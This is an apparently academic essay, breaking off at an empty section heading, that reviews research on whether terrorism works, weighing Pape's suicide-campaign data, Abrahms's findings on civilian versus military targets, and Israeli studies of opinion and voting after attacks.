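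Pape argues that a suicide campaign can somewhat increase the harm a state suffers by resisting, because the state finds it harder to adapt to these attacks than to air raids or sanctions. It doesn't change how much the state values what it is defending. He therefore expected groups that had won moderate concessions with moderate violence to conclude, wrongly, that more violence would win larger ones. Their attempts would probably fail unless they acquired far more destructive weapons.

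He therefore advised governments to rely more on borders and physical separation than on military offensives or concessions, neither of which he thought worked for long on its own. If a government does concede, he advised doing so in one step if possible. Drawn-out concessions look like delaying tactics to the attackers' community and give the attackers a reason and an opportunity to strike again. The Oslo withdrawals were drawn out in this way, with a series of missed dates.

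### Few governments, and many military targets

Abrahms points out that ten of the 11 campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that six were against Israel alone. Four of the six concessions also came from Israel, two of them from the same prime minister during the same peace process. The table therefore contains far fewer than 11 independent tests of whether suicide campaigns win concessions.

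The choice of targets is a bigger problem for using these campaigns to judge whether killing civilians works. Crenshaw (2007) observes in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*, a review of 13 books, that Hezbollah, the Tamil Tigers and the PKK aimed their suicide attacks mainly at military or government targets. In Pape's own list, nine of the 14 attacks that preceded the Sri Lankan talks hit the armed forces, two hit the defence minister and his ministry, and three killed leading politicians, among them the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. The Tigers also killed many civilians. Their truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo in 1996 killed about 90 people and injured more than a thousand, but it was part of the campaign that won no concessions.

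Of the six concessions Pape grades, the three he thinks were clearly due to pressure all followed campaigns directed mainly at soldiers and officials. The other three, which he describes as less clear-cut, followed Hamas campaigns directed mainly at civilians. His data give some support to the idea that suicide attacks can help a group drive out an army, but much less to the idea that a group can win concessions by attacking civilians.

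### What a list of suicide attacks cannot show

Another objection concerns the cases that Pape left out. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, direct it at his claim that foreign occupation makes suicide terrorism more likely, but it bears on his success rate as well. Pape collected only suicide attacks. Using his total of 4,155 terrorist attacks for the period, his evidence on occupation fills half of a two-by-two table:

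| | Aimed at ending an occupation | Other aims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide attacks | 178 | 10 | 188 |
| Other attacks | unknown | unknown | 3,967 |

The top row, with 178 suicide attacks aimed at an occupation and 10 that were not, is not enough to show that occupation leads to suicide attacks. The claim requires comparing the share of suicide attacks among attacks aimed at an occupation with their share among all other attacks. Those shares can't be calculated without the bottom row, which gives the number of non-suicide attacks in each column.

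If all 3,967 other attacks were also aimed at ending an occupation, suicide attacks would make up about 4 percent of the attacks with that aim and 100 percent of the rest, and occupation would go with a much lower risk of suicide attack. If none of them were, the shares would be 100 percent and about 0.25 percent. If about 3,756 were, the shares would be equal and there would be no association. Pape's data are consistent with all three cases. Ashworth and colleagues calculate that the difference between the two shares could be anywhere from −0.957 to 0.944, but the counts in the table allow an upper limit of about 0.997, so the data rule out even less.

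In *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2008) called the accusation that his sample was biased "simply wrong". He argued that he had collected every suicide attack, so there was no sample to be biased, and that his later book examined what makes such campaigns more or less likely. In an earlier letter to the *Chicago Maroon*, his university's student newspaper, he had written that all 16 campaigns were associated with occupations. If each had been a coin flip between occupation and no occupation, he argued, that result would occur less than once in 55,000 trials. He concluded that occupation appeared to be a necessary condition for suicide terrorism, though not a sufficient one. He also conceded, in a passage that Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism* reproduces, that the 2003 article had made no explicit effort to measure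 what separated the cases with suicide terrorism from those without.

In their rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues argue that even a complete list of suicide attacks is inadequate because it leaves out disputes in which no such attacks occurred. The coin flip assumes that half of all the relevant disputes involve an occupation, which nobody has established. By the same method, a medical examiner who found that all 16 people who died last week drank water could conclude that water is dangerous. They also doubt that occupation is necessary. A researcher who had studied all the suicide attacks up to 1986 would have found almost none outside Hezbollah's campaign, and might have concluded that only Shia extremists used them, a year before the Tamil Tigers began. They count 50 suicide attacks from 2003 onwards in Pakistan, which was neither a democracy nor under foreign occupation.

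I find no good reply to the water example in Pape's answers.

 

Pape's list of suicide attacks may not even be complete. It includes 75 by the Tamil Tigers up to 2001. Crenshaw cites one researcher who counts more than 170 by 2003 and another who estimates between 100 and 200.

Pape included campaigns that failed, so six out of 11 is a fair success rate for the campaigns he lists. But he has no comparison group of organizations that made similar demands of similar governments without using suicide attacks. If about half of those organizations also won concessions, the suicide attacks added little or nothing. Coercion by states is not a suitable comparison, because states make different demands and can threaten much more than punishment.

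Later work on who adopts suicide attacks suggests that a fair comparison of success rates would be difficult. According to Duck of Minerva's *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture* (2013), a post on a political science blog, data that include groups that did not use suicide attacks show no relationship between occupation and suicide bombing. Most terrorist groups felt they were under occupation and never adopted the tactic. Those that did tended to be younger and more flexible, or had ties to religious networks. Such groups might do better or worse than others for reasons unrelated to suicide attacks, a selection effect that any comparison would have to account for.

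### What became of the Tamil Tigers, the PKK and Hezbollah

Pape recorded what each government had done by the end of a campaign. Several of those outcomes did not last.

The Tamil Tigers, who used suicide attacks more than any other group in Pape's data, took them up in 1987 after seeing what Hezbollah had done in Beirut. Pape's 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, reports that their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, said a Tamil state might otherwise take 100 years and that suicide operations would bring it sooner. In 1994 Chandrika Kumaratunga ran for president of Sri Lanka on a promise of talks and extensive devolution, and the talks began that November. The Tigers went back to suicide attacks the following April. The government agreed to negotiate again in 2001, which Pape counts as another concession, and the two sides signed a ceasefire in 2002. Pape's *Suicide Terrorism and Democracy* reports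 that the Tigers had resumed suicide attacks by April 2006. They still had no state when the Sri Lankan army destroyed them and killed Prabhakaran in May 2009.

The PKK won less. Its second campaign followed Turkey's capture of its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in February 1999, and killed only the attackers. It ended when Öcalan, who was in custody, asked his followers to stop. This is the only one of the 11 campaigns that Pape says ended because the government had removed a leader. The PKK later resumed fighting by other means, but Turkey granted neither autonomy nor Öcalan's release. He was still in prison in February 2025 when he called on the group to disband, and in May it announced that it would.

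Hezbollah has the best record of the three. The American and French peacekeepers never came back, and Israel left the border strip in 2000, by which time Hezbollah had also become a political party. But its gains against Israel were not permanent. Israeli troops invaded southern Lebanon again in 2006 and in 2024, when Israel also killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. After the November 2024 ceasefire, Israel kept soldiers at five positions inside Lebanon past the agreed withdrawal date.

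### Campaigns after 2001

In *Dying to Win*, Pape extended his count to 2003 and found seven concessions after 13 completed campaigns, or 54 percent. His two additions were the second round of Sri Lankan talks and a Sikh group's attacks in Punjab, which won nothing. Moghadam (2006), in *Suicide Terrorism, Occupation, and the Globalization of Martyrdom*, analysed the campaigns differently and put the rate at 24 percent. Pape also points to Spain, which withdrew its troops from Iraq after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, as predicted in an al-Qaida planning document. But those bombers left their explosives on the trains, as Crenshaw notes, and most of them killed themselves only later, when police had cornered them, so Madrid is not a success for suicide attacks in particular.

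Mohammed Hafez, whose figures Crenshaw cites, listed 443 suicide attacks in Iraq between March 2003 and February 2006, more than twice as many as Pape had found worldwide over 22 years. Pape argues that these attacks were meant to wear down the American public, although most of the victims were Iraqis. Known groups claimed responsibility for only about 40 percent of the attacks, which weakened them as a means of bargaining, because a government cannot strike a deal with an attacker it cannot identify. American troops left in 2011 on a timetable that the American and Iraqi governments had agreed in 2008, after the violence had fallen sharply, so it is hard to read the withdrawal as a simple surrender to the bombers. The campaigns in Chechnya and Kashmir, both still under way when Pape's first study ended, failed to end Russian or Indian rule, as he would have expected of demands for territory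 that a state regards as vital.

In *Cutting the Fuse* (2010), Pape and James Feldman added attacks from 2004 to 2009 and studied the largest campaigns one by one, according to a review in Foreign Policy In Focus. Their main argument is again that suicide attacks are caused by occupation by a democracy, which they think is easier to coerce than other states, as Gartenstein-Ross explains in a review of the book. Pape writes that they also found that suicide attacks decline sharply when an occupation ends. If that holds generally, a government has some reason to believe that withdrawing will reduce the harm, even when the attackers' promises are worth little. The decline is much weaker evidence that the attacks caused the withdrawal, because they would also decline if the army had left for other reasons.

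## Why attacks on civilians tend to fail where attacks on soldiers succeed

The three concessions that Pape was most confident about all followed campaigns aimed mainly at soldiers and officials. Abrahms argues that groups which mostly attack civilians fail because of whom they attack, even when their demands are modest.

In his 2006 study, Abrahms examined 42 aims of 28 groups from the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He took the aims from standard reference works and graded each outcome as a total, partial or limited success or no success, counting only the first two grades as successes. Three of the 42 aims, or 7 percent, succeeded by this measure. Hezbollah drove the peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israel out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers controlled parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990. Adding the four limited successes raises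 the rate to 17 percent. For comparison, Abrahms cites a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak tool.

Scholars dispute whether a group's stated aims are the right standard for judging success. The list also leaves out any group that won and disbanded before 2001, which lowers the success rate. But Abrahms was generous in crediting violence with every success, even where a peace process may have helped, and in not penalising groups for reprisals they had provoked.

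Success depended partly on what the groups wanted. They achieved three of their eight territorial aims. Abrahms reports that all 22 attempts to transform or destroy the target state failed. His list contains 25 such aims, but he excludes three limited successes by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Colombian guerrillas of the FARC.

He thinks the choice of target matters more. Sorting the 42 aims by each group's main target, which he took from a RAND Corporation database of incidents, gives this table:

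| Main target | Success | Limited or no success | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military and diplomatic | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Civilian | 0 | 28 | 28 |

### How little three successes can prove

If the three successes had fallen at random among the 42 aims, all three would have landed in the military row about 3 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because two of the successes belong to Hezbollah. Counted by group, nine attacked mainly military targets and 19 attacked mainly civilians. The two that succeeded, Hezbollah and the Tigers, were both among the nine, which would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time. The Tigers later lost everything they had gained. If they are left out, Hezbollah is the only successful group, and the chance that a single success would fall among the nine is about one in three.

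The true success rate could be above zero even though all 28 attempts failed. A tactic that worked 10 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 28 times in a row, so 10 percent is roughly the upper bound at the 95 percent confidence level. Treating the 19 groups as the independent cases raises the bound to about 15 percent. Both figures are still low enough to fit Abrahms's view that attacking civilians rarely works.

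The figures don't establish that attacking civilians caused the failures. Of the 28 aims in the civilian row, 18 were to transform or destroy a state or society, which no group achieved, whether it attacked civilians or soldiers. Only three were territorial: al-Qaida wanted American forces out of the Persian Gulf, the Basque group ETA wanted a Basque state, and the PKK wanted a Kurdish one. All three failed, but three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent.

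Those three aims were also harder to achieve, on average, than Hezbollah's. Hezbollah wanted foreign armies to leave, while ETA and the PKK wanted states to give up land that those states considered their own. Groups that attacked soldiers for similar aims did not do much better. Harakat ul-Mujahidin failed to win Kashmir, the Real IRA failed to unite Ireland, and the Tigers had a temporary, partial success. Al-Qaida was the only mainly civilian attacker that wanted foreign troops out, and Abrahms credits it with a limited success because American troops left Saudi Arabia. In this small sample, what a group demanded explains the outcomes about as well as whom it attacked.

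### The larger count of 2012

Abrahms's larger 2012 study, *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited*, covers 125 campaigns by 54 groups. Abrahms defines a campaign as a set of attacks that killed at least one person from the target country and that the group said were meant to win a concession from that country's government. One group can therefore appear several times under different labels. Al-Qaida's attacks on Americans in Iraq count as a guerrilla campaign because most of the targets were soldiers, while the campaign that culminated on September 11 counts as a terror campaign. A campaign counts as a success if the government complies at least partly with at least one demand.

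*Is Terrorism Effective?* (2026), a university lecture on the study, gives the results for 124 campaigns, one fewer than Abrahms's own total:

| Main target | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security forces | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Civilians | 1 | 63 | 2% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, even allowing for groups that contributed several campaigns. The upper bound on the success rate of terror campaigns, calculated as before, is about 7 percent. Their one success, the Madrid bombing of 2004, is doubtful because the opposition had already promised to bring Spain's troops home and was level in the polls before the attack. Abrahms (2016), *El terrorismo es eficaz en la teoría, pero no en la práctica*, a Spanish-language review of research on whether terrorism works, reports that the difference remained after he controlled for the groups' capability,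 the nature of their demands and other features of their tactics. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, he also controlled for the strength of the target government.

The success rate for attacks on soldiers is 60 percent in this study and 21 percent in the 2006 table. Counting partial compliance with one demand as success is an easier test than the one used in 2006, and the cases differ, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often guerrilla warfare works. The gap between civilian and military targets appears in both studies, but Abrahms did the coding in both. He acknowledges in the review that researchers who code outcomes themselves have been accused of finding what they expected. Scholars still disagree about whether the Palestinians, the IRA and the Tamil Tigers succeeded.

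Groups that attack both kinds of target are especially hard to classify. The African National Congress fought apartheid in South Africa mainly through sabotage and attacks on the state, but its bombs killed three people at a bar in Durban in 1986 and five at a restaurant near Johannesburg in 1988. Abrahms concludes that the group won despite such attacks. Some of its leaders agreed, saying the attacks "consolidated white opinion" behind the government. Their testimony is credible evidence of how white voters reacted, but we can't tell from it how much sooner apartheid would have ended without the bombs.

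Results from civil wars are mixed. Fortna found that rebel groups that used terrorism did worse than those that didn't. But Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, used monthly data on African civil wars and found that governments were more likely to include rebels in negotiations, and offered them more concessions, when the rebels carried out more terror attacks. Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality* describes preliminary evidence that violence against civilians makes rebel victory more likely.

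Abrahms and Thomas may both be right, because they measure different things. Thomas counts an invitation to talks as a gain, even if the talks collapse and the group never gets what it set out to win, as happened to the Tigers in 1994 and 1995. Abrahms would object that talks are of little use to a group that wanted a state. Thomas's result is still evidence against any claim that governments always harden their position when someone attacks their civilians. But it may also reflect how intense the war was in a given month, since a rebel army on the offensive might both kill more civilians and have more bargaining power.

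### Hostages

Hostage crises allow a tighter comparison because the demand is usually specific, the answer comes quickly, and the captors all use the same basic tactic. In *Does Terrorism Pay?*, Abrahms and Gottfried (2016) found that governments were substantially less likely to comply when the captors killed or wounded civilians. Ben Solomon's *Jerusalem Post* report on the study, *Does terrorism work?*, adds that governments made deals more readily over prisoners or money than over political demands.

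Schelling's account of coercion predicts much of this. The government can still save a living hostage, and each killing leaves the captors with less to trade. The result is also hard to interpret because captors often kill after the government has already refused, so the refusal causes the death rather than the other way around. When Islamic State beheaded the American journalist James Foley in 2014, it said it wanted to make the United States call off its military operations in Iraq. Abrahms points out in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* that President Obama then expanded the bombing and extended it to Syria. The killing plainly failed as coercion, but American policy was already moving against Islamic State before Foley died.

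Most deals in these crises are also smaller than the concessions sought in a campaign. Abrahms's 2006 study therefore excludes attacks meant only to obtain prisoners or money.

### Reading aims from effects

Abrahms bases his explanation on correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory holds that people tend to infer what someone wants from the effects of that person's actions. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room has become quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet.

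Attacks on civilians cause deaths, fear, economic damage and new limits on civil liberties. Abrahms argues that people in the target country infer the attackers' real goal from these effects and discount their stated demands. They conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society and so would not be satisfied by a concession. Attacks on an occupying army should mislead people less, because their most visible effect is to make the occupation harder to sustain, which is close to the attackers' demand that the army leave.

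He illustrates the argument with three cases, chosen because he thinks the attackers' real aims were limited.

During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, about 70 percent of Russians opposed the fighting, and President Boris Yeltsin accepted a settlement that gave Chechnya de facto independence. In September 1999 bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 people by Abrahms's count, and the government blamed Chechens. Afterwards only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, while nearly twice as many named aims such as killing Russians or bringing the country to its knees. Six months later, 73 percent supported the army's advance into Chechnya and 19 percent preferred talks. In polls from 2002 and 2003, 71 percent liked the idea of trading land for peace, but people did not trust the Chechens to keep such a deal, and the reason they gave most often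 was the terrorist acts.

That matches the theory's description of a failure of assurance almost exactly. But weeks before the bombings, fighters from Chechnya had also invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan, which was itself a good reason to doubt that they would be content with independence. The first war also included terrorism. In June 1995 Chechen fighters seized a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, more than 100 people died, and the government agreed to a ceasefire and talks. Abrahms leaves this episode out when he contrasts a guerrilla war that won concessions with a terror campaign that lost them.

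After the September 11 attacks on the United States in 2001, President George W. Bush said that Americans had seen "the true nature of these terrorists in the nature of their attacks". When someone mailed anthrax to American offices that autumn, he admitted that he had no direct evidence of a connection with September 11 but said that both were "motivated to disrupt Americans' way of life". Nobody had identified the sender, so he could only have inferred this motive from the effects. The public reasoned similarly. In one poll, only 15 percent agreed that American foreign policy was partly the reason for the September 11 attacks.

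The United States then increased its forces in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold, by Abrahms's figures, and strengthened its ties with the governments that bin Laden wanted it to abandon. The misreading may have made the response harsher, but it probably did not prevent a deal, since Abrahms finds it inconceivable that the United States would ever have met al-Qaida's demands in full.

The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising in the West Bank and Gaza from 1987 to 1991, consisted mostly of demonstrations, about 15 percent of which were violent. It killed 20 Israeli civilians. Yet 80 percent of Israelis thought its methods were mainly violent, and 66 percent thought it was directed against the existence of Israel. The political scientist Edy Kaufman found that Israelis who saw the uprising as more violent were also more likely to believe that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel, whatever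 party they supported. But people who already believed this may have paid more attention to the attacks. The case is also an awkward example of a government refusing to concede, because Israel signed the Oslo Accords in 1993, though Abrahms attributes this to American pressure and to Israeli worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population.

Abrahms's *The Credibility Paradox* (2013) tested the inference more directly, with an experiment on a national sample of American adults. He describes the design in ProSocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023). Respondents read about an invented group with a moderate demand, such as a small payment from the government. Some were told that the group had used nonviolent tactics, and others that it had killed civilians. Those told about the killings were substantially more likely to think the group's goals were extreme, although the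 demand was the same.

Because the demand did not vary, the killing must have caused the difference in belief. This is better evidence than any of the three cases provides. But the experiment compared killing civilians with killing nobody, so it does not show whether killing soldiers would have made the group look just as extreme. Abrahms needs that comparison to explain the results in his tables. The respondents were also members of the public judging a fictional group, and a cabinet with intelligence reports and a back channel to the attackers might judge differently.

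People may misread attackers' aims simply because news coverage rarely explains them. Abrahms cites an older study of how the *New York Times* and the London *Times* covered 158 terrorist incidents, which found that less than 10 percent of the coverage dealt with the attackers' grievances. Readers who never learn what a group wants have little besides the effects of its attacks from which to infer its aims.

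### What the inference does to the bargain

A government does not have to be sure that the attackers are implacable before it refuses. In the earlier worked example, an attack raised the harm expected from refusing to about 118.5, while conceding cost 100, so the government conceded. Now suppose there is a probability m that no concession will satisfy the group and that its attacks will continue in full. The expected loss from conceding becomes

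100 + 118.5m

This exceeds 118.5 when m is above 18.5/118.5, or about 16 percent, so a government that is 80 percent sure the group will stop should still refuse.

More violence helps the group only up to a point. If the government became certain that the group was strong, the harm it expected from refusing would rise to 200, and it would concede as long as m was no higher than 50 percent. A cabinet that put m at 66 percent, the share of Israelis who thought the intifada was directed against their state's existence, would concede only if it expected refusing to bring harm of about 294, which is more than any group in the example can inflict.

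Abrahms calls the inference a bias, but it need not be one. Suppose the government initially thinks that 10 percent of groups like this one are implacable. Implacable groups attack civilians with probability 0.9, and groups with limited aims do so with probability 0.4. After an attack on civilians, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2

The estimate has risen from below the 16 percent threshold to above it, though the government has made no mistake. Four in five groups would have stopped, but the government cannot tell which ones.

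A group could correct the inference by stating its demands more clearly if it were only a misunderstanding, but if it is a reasonable conclusion from the group's conduct, the group has to change that conduct, for example by observing a ceasefire or leaving civilians alone. Time may also help. Abrahms notes that the Russian and American publics became somewhat more willing to reconsider their countries' policies as the attacks receded. But waiting is of little use to a group fighting a war of attrition, because it relies on fresh attacks to keep up the pressure.

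### Would these groups have failed anyway?

One objection is that weakness may explain both why a group attacks civilians and why it fails. A bus is easier to attack than a barracks, and a group too weak to fight an army may also be too weak to win anything, whichever target it chooses.

In the 2012 study, Abrahms tested whether weakness explains why terror campaigns fail, using membership as a measure of strength. Strong groups succeeded in 29 percent of their campaigns and weak groups in 30 percent, so weakness by this measure cannot explain the failures. Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015) reports that Fortna found weaker rebel groups no more likely to use terrorism than stronger ones.

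The equality is a little suspicious, though, because stronger groups should do at least somewhat better. The most likely reason they don't is that strength is poorly measured by membership, which doesn't account for money, training, a foreign sponsor or a border to retreat across.

Comparing campaigns by the same groups solves part of this problem. Groups that waged both kinds of campaign succeeded in 31 of 46 guerrilla campaigns and in none of ten terror campaigns. Lasting differences between groups cannot explain that gap, but differences between the campaigns could. For example, one of Hezbollah's terror campaigns in this comparison is the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people. Israel had no obvious concession to make in response that would compare with leaving southern Lebanon.

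Abrahms accepts in his 2016 review that groups may turn to terrorism when they are already losing, which would make it look less effective than it is. But in 2006 he had argued that groups usually start with military targets and move to civilians as they grow stronger, citing the Chechens, al-Qaida and the first intifada. Al-Qaida fits this pattern only because he classes embassies as diplomatic targets, though its 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people, most of them African civilians. A group can also become better organised without getting closer to winning.

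Abrahms's later work points to weak leadership as a more serious rival explanation. With Philip Potter, he found that groups with weak leaders are more likely to attack civilians, because junior members gain status from atrocities, lack the resources to attack harder targets and understand the political risks less well. Drone strikes that killed leaders made such attacks more likely. Leaders who cannot control their members also cannot credibly promise to stop the violence, so a government would be right to refuse their demands even if it understood them perfectly. Counting a group's members would not measure how well its leaders control them.

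Hidden problems such as weakness, desperation and poor leadership could plausibly explain a good part of the gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it. Suppose such problems doom some terror campaigns, whatever their targets, but no guerrilla campaigns. If target choice made no difference, the other terror campaigns would succeed 60 percent of the time, like the guerrilla campaigns. About 97 percent of terror campaigns would then have to be doomed to bring their overall success rate down to one in 64. If some guerrilla campaigns were doomed as well, that share would have to be even higher.

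The kind of concession may explain more. Soldiers stationed abroad are out of reach once they go home, so a government that withdraws them ends most of the harm whether or not it trusts the attackers. Civilians in its own cities stay exposed after any concession, and their safety depends on the group keeping its word. In the worked example, withdrawal would remove the term 118.5m almost entirely, and even a group that the government thought implacable could win. That would explain Hezbollah's victories without appealing to psychology. It also implies that attacks on soldiers should work much less well when the army is defending what it regards as home, as Harakat ul-Mujahidin found in Kashmir. Abrahms's control for the nature of the demands may not capture this, because in 2006 he classed both expelling a foreign army and breaking up a state as limited aims. He also does not claim that attacking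 soldiers is a reliable way to win, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his 2018 book, *Rules for Rebels*. In his larger sample, 24 of the 60 guerrilla campaigns won nothing.

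## How attacks change what voters will concede

Abrahms's explanation of why terrorism fails depends on how the public in the target country reacts, which researchers can study directly. In a democracy, killing civilians wins a concession through public opinion only if it makes voters more willing to concede and that willingness then changes policy. In 2002, Abdel Karim Aweis, a leader of the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian armed group linked to Fatah, told the *New York Times* that his group meant to raise Israeli losses until the Israeli public demanded a withdrawal from the West Bank and Gaza.

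Most of the good evidence comes from Israel, where attacks have hit some places much harder than others and researchers have surveyed voters before every parliamentary election since 1969.

### Opinion in the places that attackers hit

*Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) uses the surveys from the six elections between 1988 and 2006. It leaves out Arab citizens and settlers, whom the early surveys did not consistently include. The table gives the national percentages and the number of civilians killed in the year before each election, excluding deaths in the West Bank and Gaza.

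| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 1999 | 2003 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would give up territory for peace | 39.5 | 49.8 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| Would accept a Palestinian state | 26.0 | 29.0 | 48.2 | 55.4 | 48.6 | 66.8 |
| Call themselves right-wing | 50.4 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| Would vote for the right-wing bloc | 52.9 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 32.8 |
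| Civilians killed | 6 | 11 | 71 | 2 | 275 | 19 |

Willingness to give up territory rose over a period in which violence also rose, but so much else changed in those 18 years that the two trends say little about each other. Gould and Klor therefore compared 18 subdistricts, the areas into which Israel divides its districts. Their main model is

support for concessions = aT + bT² + personal characteristics + subdistrict effect + year effect

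where T is the number of civilians killed in the respondent's subdistrict in the 12 months before the election, per 1,000 residents. The subdistrict effect removes lasting differences between places, such as Tel Aviv being more dovish than Jerusalem. The year effect removes anything that moved the whole country equally. What remains is whether opinion changed more in the subdistricts where deaths rose more.

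This comparison would be misleading if attackers chose places where opinion was already shifting, but Gould and Klor found no sign that they did. Changes in local deaths were unrelated to changes in population size, the unemployment rate or the share of ultra-Orthodox Jews, and opinion at one election did not predict where attackers would strike before the next. These tests cover the obvious differences between places but can't rule out every hidden one.

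With T alone in the model, attacks have no detectable effect. The estimate for a is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.45. Once the squared term is in, the effect becomes large and statistically significant:

effect on support = 3.65T − 34.7T²

Israelis' support for concessions rises with local deaths until these reach about 0.053 per 1,000 residents in a year, or about 26 deaths in a subdistrict of 500,000 people. The curve implies a gain of nearly 10 percentage points at this peak. Support then falls, and the gain disappears at about 0.105 per 1,000, or about 53 deaths in the same subdistrict. Beyond that, residents are less willing to concede than if there had been no attacks. For the median respondent in 2003, the previous year's attacks raised the probability of supporting concessions by 4.2 points, almost a fifth of the gap between religious and secular Israelis.

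Only seven of the 102 combinations of subdistrict and year reached the first threshold, where one more death would have reduced support. Six were in 2003 (Jerusalem, Tel Aviv, Sharon, Hadera, Afula and Zefat), and the seventh was Jerusalem in 1996. Jerusalem in 2003, with 0.11 deaths per 1,000 residents, was the only case with a negative total effect, a loss of about 2 points as calculated from the formula.

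In the earlier worked example, more attacks won concessions only until the government became too sure that the group was implacable, so one would expect a decline after some level of violence. Gould and Klor suggest that the decline may occur for this reason or because repeated attacks lose their shock. Their data can't separate the two explanations. The exact thresholds are also unreliable, because only seven cases lie past the turning point.

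The general shape holds up better, both when they leave out Jerusalem, or Jerusalem and Tel Aviv together, and when they count attacks instead of deaths. The evidence for it is weaker when they restrict the sample to 1996–2006 to avoid a large change in the wording of the question about territory. The two terms are then no longer jointly significant (p = 0.16 and 0.24 in the two main versions of the model). The terms are highly significant for 2003 and 2006 alone, when the wording was identical.

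Attacks raised support for giving up territory most among Israelis who were religious, less educated, younger or of Asian or African family background. Most of these people leaned right. Their support also had more room to rise, since only 28 percent of religious respondents favoured giving up territory over the whole period, against 57 percent of secular ones. Attacks by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had about the same effect as attacks in general, although those groups demanded far more than the West Bank and Gaza. This is evidence against Abrahms's view that the public infers extreme aims from the killing of civilians, at least at the levels of violence that most Israeli towns experienced.

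### What happened to the country as a whole

A government deciding whether to withdraw cares about opinion in the whole country, but the year effects remove changes in opinion that the whole country shares. Suppose a bombing in Haifa makes people everywhere 6 points less willing to concede, but fear also makes Haifa's residents 4 points more willing than they would otherwise have been. Support for concessions then falls by 2 points in Haifa and by 6 elsewhere. The model would correctly estimate a local effect of plus 4, but someone who mistook this for the total effect would conclude that the bombing had made voters more willing to concede.

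Gould and Klor looked for effects on nearby places, and the result depended on which places they counted as near. Deaths in adjacent subdistricts slightly raised support for concessions, while deaths elsewhere in the same district slightly lowered it. Neither estimate measures any reaction that all Israelis shared.

The national figures give some reason to think that this shared reaction was hostile. The survey used the same question about territory in 1996 and 1999, and again in 2003 and 2006. Support for territorial concessions was lower in the deadlier year of each pair, at 42.8 percent in 1996 against 50.2 in 1999, and 55.0 in 2003 against 56.8 in 2006. Because the deadlier year came first both times, a steady drift towards compromise could also explain the pattern. But it can't explain why acceptance of a Palestinian state fell by 7 points between 1999 and 2003, while the share of Israelis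 who called themselves right-wing rose by 13. In those years the second intifada, a far more violent Palestinian uprising than the first, killed hundreds of Israeli civilians.

Support for giving up territory rose by 5 points over the same four years, but a change in the survey could account for much of the increase. The 1999 survey offered seven answers, and Gould and Klor counted people who chose the middle one as unwilling to give up territory. The 2003 survey offered four answers and no middle, so people who had been undecided had to choose a side.

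The study is good evidence that people near the attacks became more willing to concede than people further away. But a comparison between subdistricts cannot support the claim that terrorism moved "the entire political landscape to the left". Six elections are also too few to settle the matter, because peace talks, their collapse and changes of government all happened alongside the violence.

### Votes for the right

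Attacks also pushed Israelis towards the parties least inclined to concede. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, compared election results across localities and over time. An attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right-wing bloc's share of the two-bloc vote there by 1.35 percentage points. The blocs were so evenly matched that even this small change could matter. Deaths closer to the election had larger effects.

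In left-leaning localities, local deaths from terrorism moved voters to the right, while deaths elsewhere in the country moved them to the left. Berrebi and Klor conclude that terrorism polarised the electorate. If so, a campaign of attacks may increase support both for leaving the territories and for crushing the attackers, without producing a majority for a concession.

Unlike Gould and Klor, they estimate the effect of the national death toll, so their model cannot also control for everything else that changed nationally between elections. In *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)*, Hlavac (2010) makes the related argument that comparing places helps address the possibility that attackers choose where to strike according to local politics, but not the possibility that they choose when to strike. The objection is reasonable, though he does not show that the timing of attacks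 biased the result.

As the range of rockets fired from Gaza grew after 2001, more Israeli towns came under threat, for reasons that had little to do with how those towns voted. This allows a cleaner comparison between towns inside and outside the range. In *Terrorism and Voting*, Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014) found that the right-wing share of the vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in towns within range, which they attribute to the mere threat of attack.

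Elster, in *Rockets and Votes*, also finds that the vote moved to the right, but attributes the shift to actual rocket fire rather than to being within range. Elster used property-damage claims to measure how badly each locality was hit between 1999 and 2015, and found that the right's vote share rose by about 4 points with each additional thousand claims. The disagreement matters for a theory in which coercion works through fear of future harm. But being hit is also the best evidence a town has that it will be hit again, so Elster's result doesn't show that voters were reacting only to past attacks.

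### How both findings could be true

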